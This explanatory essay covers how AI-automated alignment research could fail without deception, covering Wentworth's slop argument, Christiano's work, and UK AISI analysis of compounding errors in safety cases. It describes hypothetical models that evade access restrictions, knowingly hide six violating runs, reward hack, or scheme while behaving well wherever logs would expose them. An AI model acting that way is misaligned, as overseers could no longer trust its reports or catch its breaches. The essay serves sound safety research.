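# Flawed but Non-Deceptive AI Alignment Research as a Route to Catastrophe

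## What it means to automate alignment research, and how it can fail without deception

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have teams for it, as do some universities, charities and government institutes. These teams develop training methods, which change how a model behaves, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. They also write tests, which put a model in situations where a bad tendency would show, and develop theories, for instance of when good behaviour in one setting will carry over to another. In safety assessments, they gather the results and judge whether a particular model is safe to use. A developer may present that judgement as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by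 evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work, including choosing, running or judging the experiments. Leading developers intend to move towards it. One obvious danger is deceit, since a model with aims of its own might sabotage research meant to constrain it. But the plan could also go badly wrong without deceit. A model with no hidden aim could produce research that is flattering, overconfident or subtly mistaken, and people who accepted it could then build a dangerous system, believing they had made it safe.

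### The plan to hand over the work

OpenAI published its plan for automating alignment research in August 2022. *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, begins by acknowledging that nobody knows of a solution to alignment that will keep working however capable systems become. The three proposed building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and having that system look for a solution. They expected it to be easier to align than a system much smarter than people, because it would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields. They also believed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", so human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing what AI systems had done.

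This approach relies heavily on the reviewing, which OpenAI planned to support with scalable oversight, a set of methods, often using AI assistance, for judging work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. For example, the company had already trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who had the comments found 50% more flaws on average.

The 2022 statement lists several ways this could go wrong. Models might learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear. Using AI to help with evaluation could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. Lessons from the language models of the time might not carry over to far more capable systems. And the weakest model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first. All but the last of these problems could occur even if the AI doing the research were harmless.

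In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that people would hand over one type of task after another. He said they would want to reach 99% or 99.9% of tasks, to get 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as much research output. If output rises a hundredfold and the number of human reviewers stays the same, each result gets about a hundredth as much human attention as before.

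OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, but it kept the plan. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says such a system could also do safety or alignment research. For now, people at the company set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic is also delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI systems, according to its *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Anthropic has published a proof of concept for automated alignment research, in which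 AI agents beat the company's own baselines on a small-scale safety problem.

### How far AI already speeds up research

The most detailed outside look at this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. The team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

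That figure is uncertain. It is based on an index of benchmark scores that has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is even more tentative. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

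If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates the speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all the extra growth. If they used to account for half of total growth, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones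 run out. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a speed-up of about 10, but warns that much more or much less is plausible. Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. Engineering is only part of research, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to show how unsettled these estimates are.

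METR's finding is about "well-specified tasks", but many of the questions that matter most for safety are fuzzy, meaning they have no quick, objective test of success. Checking whether a training method lowers a model's score on a given test is well specified, while judging whether a safety argument is sound, or whether a low score means the model is safe, is fuzzy. METR's figures measure progress in capabilities and don't show how good AI has become at fuzzy tasks. Bot Mutiny reports that, even in training models, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of the work fully on its own.

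It is also unclear how much of the new research capacity goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow. Yet Bot Mutiny recounts that, midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split.

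Leike anticipated in March 2022 that AI might already be automating machine learning in general by the time it could contribute much to alignment. In a post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike observed that empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same activities as other machine learning researchers. Developers could therefore end up with a great deal of AI research, and ever stronger models to apply it to, before anyone has established how far to trust AI on the fuzzy questions.

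### Slop, scheming and the cases between

In this debate, "slop" means AI output that looks good to those who judge it but is wrong or worthless in ways they miss, without any intent to deceive. "Scheming" means deliberately hiding misaligned aims from developers in order to gain or keep the power to pursue them later. The researcher John Wentworth has argued that slop is more likely to lead to disaster, though others disagree. A lot of bad research would not fit neatly into either category, so it also helps to ask whether the model that produced it knows the work is bad and whether the model has an aim that lasts beyond the task. Here, a model "knows" about a flaw if information about the flaw affects what it does or what it writes in its reasoning.

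In a hypothetical example, a developer's current model gets around access restrictions in 8% of test runs, when they prevent it from finishing a task. The developer asks the same model to find a training method that removes this tendency. The model writes several thousand practice situations, trains a copy of itself with a penalty for every breach, and tests the copy on 2,000 new situations. Breaches fall from 8% to 0.1%, and the model reports that the method removes the tendency.

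Every situation in the test fits inside a single session with a complete log, because the current model cannot carry a plan from one session to the next. A stronger system could spread a breach over several sessions, so that no single log would show it. The penalties might have taught the copy to respect restrictions, or only to avoid breaches that show up in a log. Both lessons produce the same behaviour in the current model, so the test could not distinguish them even with two million more situations of the same sort.

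Several quite different models could have written that report. In the simplest case, the model lacks the ability to reason well enough about systems stronger than itself and does not consider a breach across sessions. Asking it to try harder will not help. It does not detect the flaws in its work, and it has no aim beyond the task.

The model may also have the ability but not use it. Developers can do a poor job of elicitation, which means getting a model to use its full ability on a task. If someone had asked this model to list the ways a stronger system could pass the test and keep the tendency, it would have put breaches across sessions near the top. But nobody asked, and its training had rewarded tidy experiments more than looking for holes in them. It is a little arbitrary whether to say that such a model "knows" its report is bad. It has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it in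 the work, so by the standard above it does not know. Again, the model has no lasting aim. This failure is especially likely on fuzzy tasks, which are harder to score and therefore harder to train for.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what its user or evaluator wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. For example, if a request mentions that the team hopes to have a fix before a launch, the model might make its conclusion more favorable. It may be unaware of the gap in its test, or it may know about the gap and mention it to a reader who sounds doubtful but not to one who sounds hopeful. It is only trying to please the person it is working for at the time.

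An overconfident model notices the gap in its evidence but underestimates its importance. It writes that the method "removes the tendency" when the evidence supports only "removes the tendency within single sessions". The model believes its report, so it isn't knowingly doing bad work, and it has no hidden aim.

Apparent-success-seeking is the hardest case to classify. It means acting to make a task look well done, whether or not it is, with no longer-term hidden plan. In a variation on the earlier example, a fault leaves 40 of the 2,000 runs with incomplete logs, and the copy breaks a restriction in six of those 40. The six violations should have been a serious warning, but the model throws out all 40 runs as defective and knowingly leaves the violations unmentioned. This behaviour is close to reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure of success by a route its designers did not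 intend, and there is some evidence that models are aware when they are doing that. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes work in which researchers monitored the reasoning that models write out before they answer, catalogued cases of reward hacking, and concluded that the models were aware that nobody wanted the cheating.

A model that hides six bad results deceives its reviewers in the everyday sense of the word, so the strict definition of slop does not cover it. But its behavior is directed at getting this report to pass, and it has no aim that outlasts the task. Once the report has passed, the model, unlike a schemer, has no reason to keep the secret, behave well for months while it waits for an opportunity, or work with other copies of itself.

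The distinctions affect how a developer can catch the error. If the model knows about the error, the developer may learn of it by reading the model's reasoning or by questioning the model in a way that rewards honesty. Otherwise, somebody has to find the error in the work itself.

### From a wrong report to a dangerous successor

In the original version, the model has simply missed the problem. Two people review the report, read the code, and rerun the experiment, and they get the same numbers. A second AI system also reviews the report, but it comes from the same family of models and misses the same problem. The two models' errors are correlated because they share a cause, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All the reviewers approve, and the developer applies the method to the model's successor, a far more capable system that can work for weeks across many sessions. The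 successor easily passes the old test, and its safety case cites the report's result.

The successor's behaviour depends on what it learned in training. It may get round restrictions whenever the breach would not show in a single log, simply to finish its current task. In a system with wide access to a company's computers, this could already do serious harm. The successor may also be scheming, which would be worse. Training that penalises only visible breaches favours any system that avoids them, whatever its reasons, including a model with aims of its own that behaves well wherever a log would expose it. The researcher model hid nothing at any stage, and its research need not have created the successor's aims. It was enough that the method failed to remove them, the test failed to reveal them, and a safety case gave people grounds to stop looking.

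A reviewer who tried a task spanning several sessions might have exposed the gap. The mistake becomes harder to undo after the handoff, when people start relying on AI systems' judgement about safety without fully checking it. Suppose the developer makes the successor its next alignment researcher and reaches the handoff soon afterwards. The safety research would then come from a system with a motive to falsify it. If a catastrophe followed, investigators would find a scheming AI, and they would have to examine the previous generation's work to find the faulty test that failed to catch it.

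## The case that flawed research is a larger danger than scheming

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that most of the danger from AI arises in roughly this way, with flawed research by early systems leaving later ones unsafe. The essay, posted on the forum LessWrong, criticises control research, the search for safety measures that would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if a model deliberately tried to get round them. Wentworth thinks such measures address only a small part of the danger, because they deal only with scheming, and only in the first AI systems capable enough to transform research. He does not argue that the measures would fail.

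### From early systems to superintelligence

Wentworth begins with a two-stage model of the future that he admits is too simple. First, developers build early transformative AI, which has roughly human ability and can greatly speed up research, including AI research. Then they build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He expects a superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people have already solved some hard technical problems, which he thinks nobody yet knows how to solve. He doubts that early transformative AI, which is much weaker, will kill everyone, whether by scheming or otherwise.

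According to Wentworth, many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% to 20% because that is how likely they think an early system is to scheme successfully. He finds the range sensible for that one event, but he thinks most of the total risk arises later, when developers build stronger systems.

On this view, the most important thing about an early system is whether it solves the alignment problems of later ones. In the scenario Wentworth considers most typical, a developer's alignment team asks its new AI for a solution and gets slop, a proposal that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The team has only worked on weaker models, so it has little idea what a real solution would look like, and it can't test the proposal on a superintelligence without building one and risking everyone's lives. The team decides that it has solved the problem. The developer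 applies the proposal, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late or not at all.

A team can come to trust flawed research in many ways. The AI may be sycophantic and come up with clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. A researcher may ask it to attack its own proposal and get a defence that sounds good but has a fatal gap, since it is easier to find arguments that convince these particular people than to solve the problem. Or someone may examine the AI with good tools, correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and then trust its proposal, which could still be wrong. Developers who see scheming as the main obstacle to handing research over to AI are especially likely to make this last mistake, because they go ahead once they have fixed scheming or found none.

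Wentworth thinks adding more stages to the model makes little difference. If there are several generations between the first transformative AI and superintelligence, each has to solve the alignment problems of the next. The first therefore has to begin a chain of sound research that continues until superintelligence, and measures that only prevent deception in the first AI leave most of the danger in place.

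### A client who cannot judge the work

Wentworth made a more general version of the argument two years earlier, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). It starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position, because they wouldn't know what to ask for or which requests make sense.

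The expert in the sketch is at least competent and well-intentioned. Real clients have to find such a person first, and telling an expert from a confident fraud takes some expertise. Wentworth compares training an AI to hiring, because developers use rewards to choose among the many kinds of behaviour a model could produce. If the people rating a model's alignment work can't distinguish expert thinking from plausible nonsense, their ratings won't reliably favour expert thinking.

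Wentworth gives a deliberately crude example of the resulting failure. A user asks GPT-3, an early language model, whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. The model answers with whatever text would typically follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and reports, accurately, that it is only predicting text. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer, although the answer has no connection with how the plan would turn out. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would find this mistake obvious, and he expects the real ones to be subtler.

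Nobody in the example knows that anything has gone wrong. Engineers usually improve a product by seeing what fails and fixing it, but they can't fix a failure they haven't noticed, so Wentworth rejects the hope that developers could start with imperfect automated research and steadily improve it. A better interface might prevent some misunderstandings, but its designer would need the same missing expertise to know which ones to prevent.

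The 2023 argument applies to dishonest experts as well as incompetent ones, since experts can benefit from hiding the faults in their work. It therefore explains why either flawed research or scheming could get past the people in charge, but it doesn't show that flawed research is the larger danger. Only the 2025 essay makes that claim, which needs further premises about how often early systems will scheme.

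Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more about the subject. Even partial understanding should help, because it makes some mistakes easier to spot. He repeated this view at the end of 2025 in his annual update to *The Plan*, the research strategy he follows with his collaborators. He grants there that if powerful AI is coming soon, people will have to outsource some of the work. He still expects human understanding to be the main bottleneck, since somebody has to distinguish slop from real progress, so his team intends to stay with basic theory until very late. Critics reply that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that holds for alignment, even a client with modest expertise has more protection than the sketch suggests.

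### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a related failure on the scale of a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but this method can't help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Machine learning lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Law enforcement, for instance, might become very good at reducing complaints and creating a sense of security, and eventually do it by hiding its own failures.

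At first people notice such problems and respond by choosing better measures or banning the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for humans to reason out and come to depend on trial and error, with success again defined by something easy to measure. There may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while. In the essay's second part, Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of worse to come.

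The same reasoning applies to alignment research. Reviewers' approval is easy to measure, and so is a fall in bad behaviour on a test, such as the drop from 8% to 0.1% in the earlier example. But developers want a method that will still work in a system nobody has built yet. An AI trained by trial and error could get steadily better at winning approval and reducing bad behaviour on tests without getting any better at finding such a method.

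Christiano's story is slower than Wentworth's. Humans gradually lose influence across the whole economy, without a single false solution or one company's decisive error causing it. But he notes that if AI progress were fast enough, similar problems would occur inside an AI lab, which is close to the situation Wentworth describes. The two differ more on scheming. The second part of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that behave well in order to gain influence, and he treats this as one of the two most important problems, without ranking it below the first. Even in the first part, trial and error eventually produces sophisticated manipulation. A system can adopt deceptive methods because they scored well, without any long-term plan, so a world that gets what it measures could contain a lot of deceit.

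### Why more capable AI might still produce slop

Slop might be temporary. A commenter on Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), which builds on Wentworth's essay, argued that an AI that gives sloppy answers is in effect a mediocre AI, whatever hidden knowledge it may have. A more powerful AI, if aligned, would help everybody make fewer mistakes.

In the comments under his 2025 essay, Wentworth answered a similar objection with two reasons why ability alone may not be enough. The first comes from imitation. A very strong language model might write excellent alignment research in response to one prompt, but write what a less competent person would in response to another, because it correctly predicts that such text comes next. It can do this without ever considering that a better answer exists. The second comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. When work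 is hard to verify, the people scoring it have predictable biases, and work that appeals to those biases can score higher than good work. Training then selects for slop, and a more capable model will be better at producing slop that scores well.

Wentworth expects AI systems to make real, checkable breakthroughs in other fields while still producing slop in alignment. In early 2025 he saw early signs of this pattern, because AI did its most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, where checking is easiest. If he is right, a developer can't infer from an AI's success in physics or biology that its safety research is sound. But his median guess at the time was that strong AI would first require another advance as large as the transformer, the design behind current language models, and he thought it made much less sense to project the current pattern onto a different kind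 of system.

The same pressures could make an AI's mistakes look reassuringly consistent. Suppose most experts in a field believe the same wrong answer, and a model earned good ratings during training for agreeing with them. It will give that answer however a user words the question, and support it with the experts' arguments. Wentworth claims only that overcoming this takes more than asking the question twice, not that it is very hard.

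The commenter's point still has some merit, since greater ability would fix errors that come only from an AI's weak reasoning. Fixing the other errors requires a way to train or question the model so that it uses its ability on the actual problem. Wentworth's argument depends on developers failing to find one for alignment while succeeding in fields where work is easier to test.

### How much depends on alignment being hard

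One reader of the 2025 essay illustrated the two-stage model with invented numbers: a 10% risk of catastrophe from early systems and, if humanity survives those, a 99% risk from later ones. Humanity's chance of surviving both stages is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Removing the early risk would raise it only to 1%. The table below keeps the early risk at 10%, assumes that all of it comes from scheming, and varies the later risk.

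| Risk from later systems, if humanity survives the early ones | Total risk | Total risk without early scheming | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.1% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 47% |

Wentworth's claim that preventing early scheming leaves nearly all of the danger is clearly right in the top row and still right in the middle row. In the bottom row, early scheming accounts for almost half of the total, so his conclusion no longer follows. The later risk covers every way a later system could cause a catastrophe, including its own scheming, so a high number in the first column isn't an estimate of the risk from slop alone.

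The reader who invented the numbers was instead arguing that a problem can be a small share of the total risk and still deserve a lot of money. Suppose a billion dollars could cut the early risk from 10% to 5%, or the later risk from 99% to 98%. Spending it on the early risk would raise the chance of survival from 0.9% to 0.95%, while spending it on the later risk would double the chance to 1.8%. The reader concluded that both were worth billions, because even a small gain in the odds of human survival is so valuable.

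The later risk depends largely on how hard alignment is. If fairly ordinary methods are enough to align a superintelligence, a team could rely on mediocre research and still be safe, because many of the proposals that look good would also work. If only a few unusual ideas would work, research selected for looking good will probably miss them. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* places the difficulty between these two cases. Based on person-years of effort, it suggests that AI safety is harder than making steam engines safe but probably less hard than the Apollo programme, and that perhaps 10–20% of the work is done. It nevertheless doubts that the rest will be ready in time, and is uncomfortable with letting AI align itself unsupervised. So Wentworth's argument may hold even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard, as long as the work takes longer than developers are willing to wait.

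### How different later systems have to be

Even if later systems carry a high risk, the problem might still be visible in earlier ones. It must stay hidden only if the later systems differ in ways that today's tests and methods miss. Wentworth illustrates this possibility with models that reason in writing before they answer. At present a person can read that reasoning and look for signs of a plot. But suppose developers reach much stronger AI by lengthening the reasoning enormously, until it resembles the records of an entire society. Nobody could read more than a tiny part, and spot checks would mean little without the context. Some part would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. Readers might also learn little about the system's effects from its words, just as a charity can endlessly discuss reducing poverty while its work does something else. Reading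 the reasoning would no longer be a reliable check, even though the later model grew out of the same design as the early one.

This is only one possible route to stronger AI, and Wentworth picked it to make a point. Others share the general worry. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues write in *Sequent*, the announcement of their new nonprofit research organisation, that the experimental programmes at AI labs are unlikely to give anyone confidence before training a superintelligence that it will go well. They founded the organisation to pursue that confidence, so they have a stake in the claim, but they are also well placed to judge it. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts alignment with capabilities. Revenue gives developers a fairly objective measure of whether their AI is more capable, and they can try again if an attempt to improve it fails. But people can evaluate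 alignment only by judgement that may itself be faulty, and a bad enough failure would leave nobody to make a second attempt.

The conclusion weakens if each new system is only slightly stronger than the last. Developers can then test each system on tasks close to the ones it will perform, so they are more likely to find flaws in the previous generation's research while they can still fix them. Another commenter argues that early AI doesn't have to solve the alignment of superintelligence. On this view, the aim should be to build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which is notably easier, and let them continue the work.

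Wentworth's chain of generations is partly an answer to this. If each of ten generations had a 95% chance of aligning the next, and a single failure were fatal, the chain would succeed only about 60% of the time. The odds are better if people can detect a failure and go back a step, and small differences in ability between generations make both easier. But they don't guarantee much time for either. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a developer could pass through several generations before anyone had properly studied the first.

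### Whether the argument needs careless developers

Some of the scenarios in the 2025 essay depend on careless or cynical developers. In one, the company never asks its alignment team to work on superintelligence. In another, its leaders want the team mainly for appearances. In a third, a large organisation garbles a good proposal while implementing it. None of these requires an AI to produce flawed research, so they support Wentworth's claim that early scheming is a small part of the danger, but not the further claim that slop is a large part.

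One commenter objected that no technical research could prevent failures of leadership. Wentworth replied that it could help a great deal, because in a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, organisations coordinate more easily, regulators can base their rules on sound models, and ordinary researchers are less likely to fool themselves. This is a reasonable answer for the garbled proposal, but it is less convincing for leaders who never ask the question, since they would also have to take an interest in the answer.

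The central story doesn't require bad intentions, because a team working in good faith can accept slop, but it does require people to stake everything on a solution they can't test. A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 essay suggests that outsourcing alignment research to AI could be somewhat useful to developers who moved one step at a time, spent a long time reflecting on the AI's proposals, and had strong safeguards against deception, but adds that nobody currently knows how to build those safeguards. Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, has a worry similar to Wentworth's but is more optimistic that some employees would notice the problem and that there are ways to reduce it. Another commenter on the 2025 essay thought it gave too little weight to the possibility that AI systems short of superintelligence will produce convincing evidence of the risks of racing ahead,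 which might make developers more careful.

More careful developers would reduce the risk from scheming too, so it isn't obvious how greater caution changes the comparison. Caution probably helps less against flawed research, because a careful company that catches its model scheming has a clear reason to stop, while one with a convincing but mistaken solution may think it has already been careful.

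### How likely early scheming is

Wentworth's ranking also depends on early systems rarely scheming successfully. In a comment about eight months after the essay appeared, he called this the real disagreement. He expects scheming in early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control research, expects the opposite. Wentworth acknowledged that they had not yet debated this.

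In other comments, Wentworth outlines his reasons. He says that if slop and scheming both stayed at about their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the bigger barrier to using AI to align something stronger. The systems that matter most might also arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs as able as the cleverest humans. Reading a model's written reasoning might still be enough on its own to expose a plot. AIs might not scheme by default, or their schemes might fail because they don't fully cooperate with one another. And the future might be strange enough that picturing a society of scheming AIs is misleading. Wentworth thinks these possibilities together are far more probable than the standard story about scheming. He gives no figures for them, and someone who doubts, for example, that reading a model's reasoning will keep working can reasonably give the list less weight.

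Without this premise, dividing the future into stages does little to show that flawed research is the larger danger. An early schemer could cause a disaster without attacking anyone, by giving the alignment team a method it knows to be useless. The disaster would then arrive with a later system, as it does in the story about slop. Wentworth includes such indirect attempts in what he considers a small part of the risk. But that is a judgement about how early models will behave, and the claim that superintelligence is much more dangerous than they are doesn't support it. Someone who expected early systems to sabotage alignment research routinely could agree with him about how hard alignment is and how easily bad work gets past reviewers, and still consider scheming the larger danger.

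## How separate errors could add up to a false safety assessment

In Wentworth's story, a team accepts one proposal that looks right but is wrong. A developer could also go wrong without any single bad proposal, because the case for deploying a system draws on many pieces of research. Small errors in that research, or a mistake in combining it, could make the developer wrongly confident that the system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out this argument step by step in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

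The plan they examine is a chain of AI generations like Wentworth's, in which each agent works with human researchers on aligning the next. This joint work ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. It might take the form of a safety case, a risk report or somebody's judgement. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. So each assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research.

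The paper assumes that the first agent isn't scheming. This rules out a hidden plan but still allows isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking, so the argument covers both slop and apparent-success-seeking. The paper also sets aside the case in which everyone looks for a way to align the next agent, fails and knows it. That leaves the case in which the developer fails but believes it has succeeded.

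### Why so much depends on judgement

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write an exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people do it reliably, so their ratings make good training data. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, and they think alignment research contains many of them. One is deciding what a test result implies about a property that nobody can observe directly. Researchers measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests, signals inside the model, or how well a technique works on weaker and safer models. Somebody then has to judge how much these reveal about the system being assessed.

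Tasks that look well specified require similar judgements. An agent that searches for situations where a model misbehaves has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build each situation, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Any of these choices can affect whether the experiment is valid.

Some alignment work avoids most of this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 each try to fix one known problem, such as sycophancy, and benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether the fix works. The study contrasts this set-up with the hard-to-supervise tasks in the institute's argument. But a developer who wants to use such a fix on a stronger system still has to decide, without a benchmark that settles the question, what the results imply about that system.

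Scientists have often made bad judgments and later corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The wrong theory did no harm while they tested it. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone finds the error.

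*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the same team, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to a patient tests it directly, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in the patient. Someone training an AI to make money can move in steps from a simulated trading account to a real one, and each step is riskier and more informative. According to the note, alignment probably lacks such good intermediate steps.

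### Why the remaining errors are hard to find

Suppose an agent's early reports contain 90 flaws that reviewers would notice and 10 that they wouldn't. Training the agent on the reviewers' ratings can remove the 90, but it does nothing to remove the 10. Afterwards the reviewers find nothing wrong. The reports have improved, but a clean review is now very weak evidence about how many flaws remain. Wentworth warns that training can even increase the hidden flaws that make a report more impressive. Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect to be stronger for AI research than for human research, because developers optimise AI more directly for approval. Experiments are needed to measure how strong it is in practice.

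In a forum comment, Wei Dai argues that people can fairly easily notice when an AI isn't trying very hard, even on simple tasks. Even if developers solve that problem and their models seem well aligned, the models might still make innocent mistakes on hard alignment problems and produce solutions that look good to both people and the models.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name. The name reveals the test's purpose, so the model's good behaviour is weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might not think to check the filename. The same leak can happen less visibly, because models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from subtle clues.

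Arguments that people cannot follow would be a more serious problem. A method for aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts that no human has, or on patterns an AI learned from far more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would then have no way to find an error. This is the most speculative step in the argument, since nobody knows whether a solution will need such concepts.

The volume of AI research also pressures reviewers to hurry. Agents may eventually design the measures of success as well as optimise against them. A flaw in one measure would then affect every study that uses it.

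### When a case needs every result

The next step, combining the results, can go wrong even if each result is quite reliable. Suppose a safety case needs all 20 of its results to be sound, and each has an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is flawed is about 64%. A flaw would mean that the case has failed to show that the system is safe, though the system might still be safe. To reduce the chance of at least one flaw to 5%, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw in each result to about 0.25%.

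In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply the same arithmetic to part of a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. They examine the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days, which depends on seven separate judgements all being correct. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each judgement, which they think would be extremely hard to achieve. They also note that every additional uncertain claim lowers the total confidence, so a thorough case that states its assumptions can score worse than a sloppy one that leaves them out.

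Both calculations treat errors as independent, but correlation improves the odds for a case that needs every result to be sound. If a single cause were behind every flaw in the first illustration, either all 20 results would be flawed or none would, and the chance of a flawed case would be only 5%. At the other extreme, if no two flaws ever occurred together, one of the 20 results would always be flawed. Correlated errors are harmful in the opposite kind of case, where several lines of evidence support the same conclusion and any one of them would be enough.

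### When the evidence is supposed to be redundant

Suppose a safety case fails only when three lines of evidence are all wrong, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once, the chance of failure rises to about 5.1% (5% plus 0.1% of the remaining 95%), which is about fifty times higher.

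A reviewer who studied each line separately might not see any difference. If the separate risks are lowered so that each line still has exactly a 10% chance of being wrong, shared cause included, the case still fails about 5% of the time. Adding a fourth or fifth line with the same weakness can't bring the total below 5%. To justify the original figure of 0.1%, a developer would have to show that the chance of a shared cause is well below 0.1%, which is hard to show for causes nobody has identified.

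Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that safeguards protect less when their failures are correlated. Ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing would all fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

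Dung and Mai also looked for overlap in practice by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all of their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways. The analysis is exploratory and relies on their judgement, so it can suggest where shared causes of failure might be, but not how likely they are.

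Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate that likelihood either. The 5% in the illustration is invented, and a reader who thinks the true figure is one in a million can accept the arithmetic without worrying. They claim that developers may have no good way to find out the true figure and could easily make the mistake of leaving it out.

### Where shared causes come from

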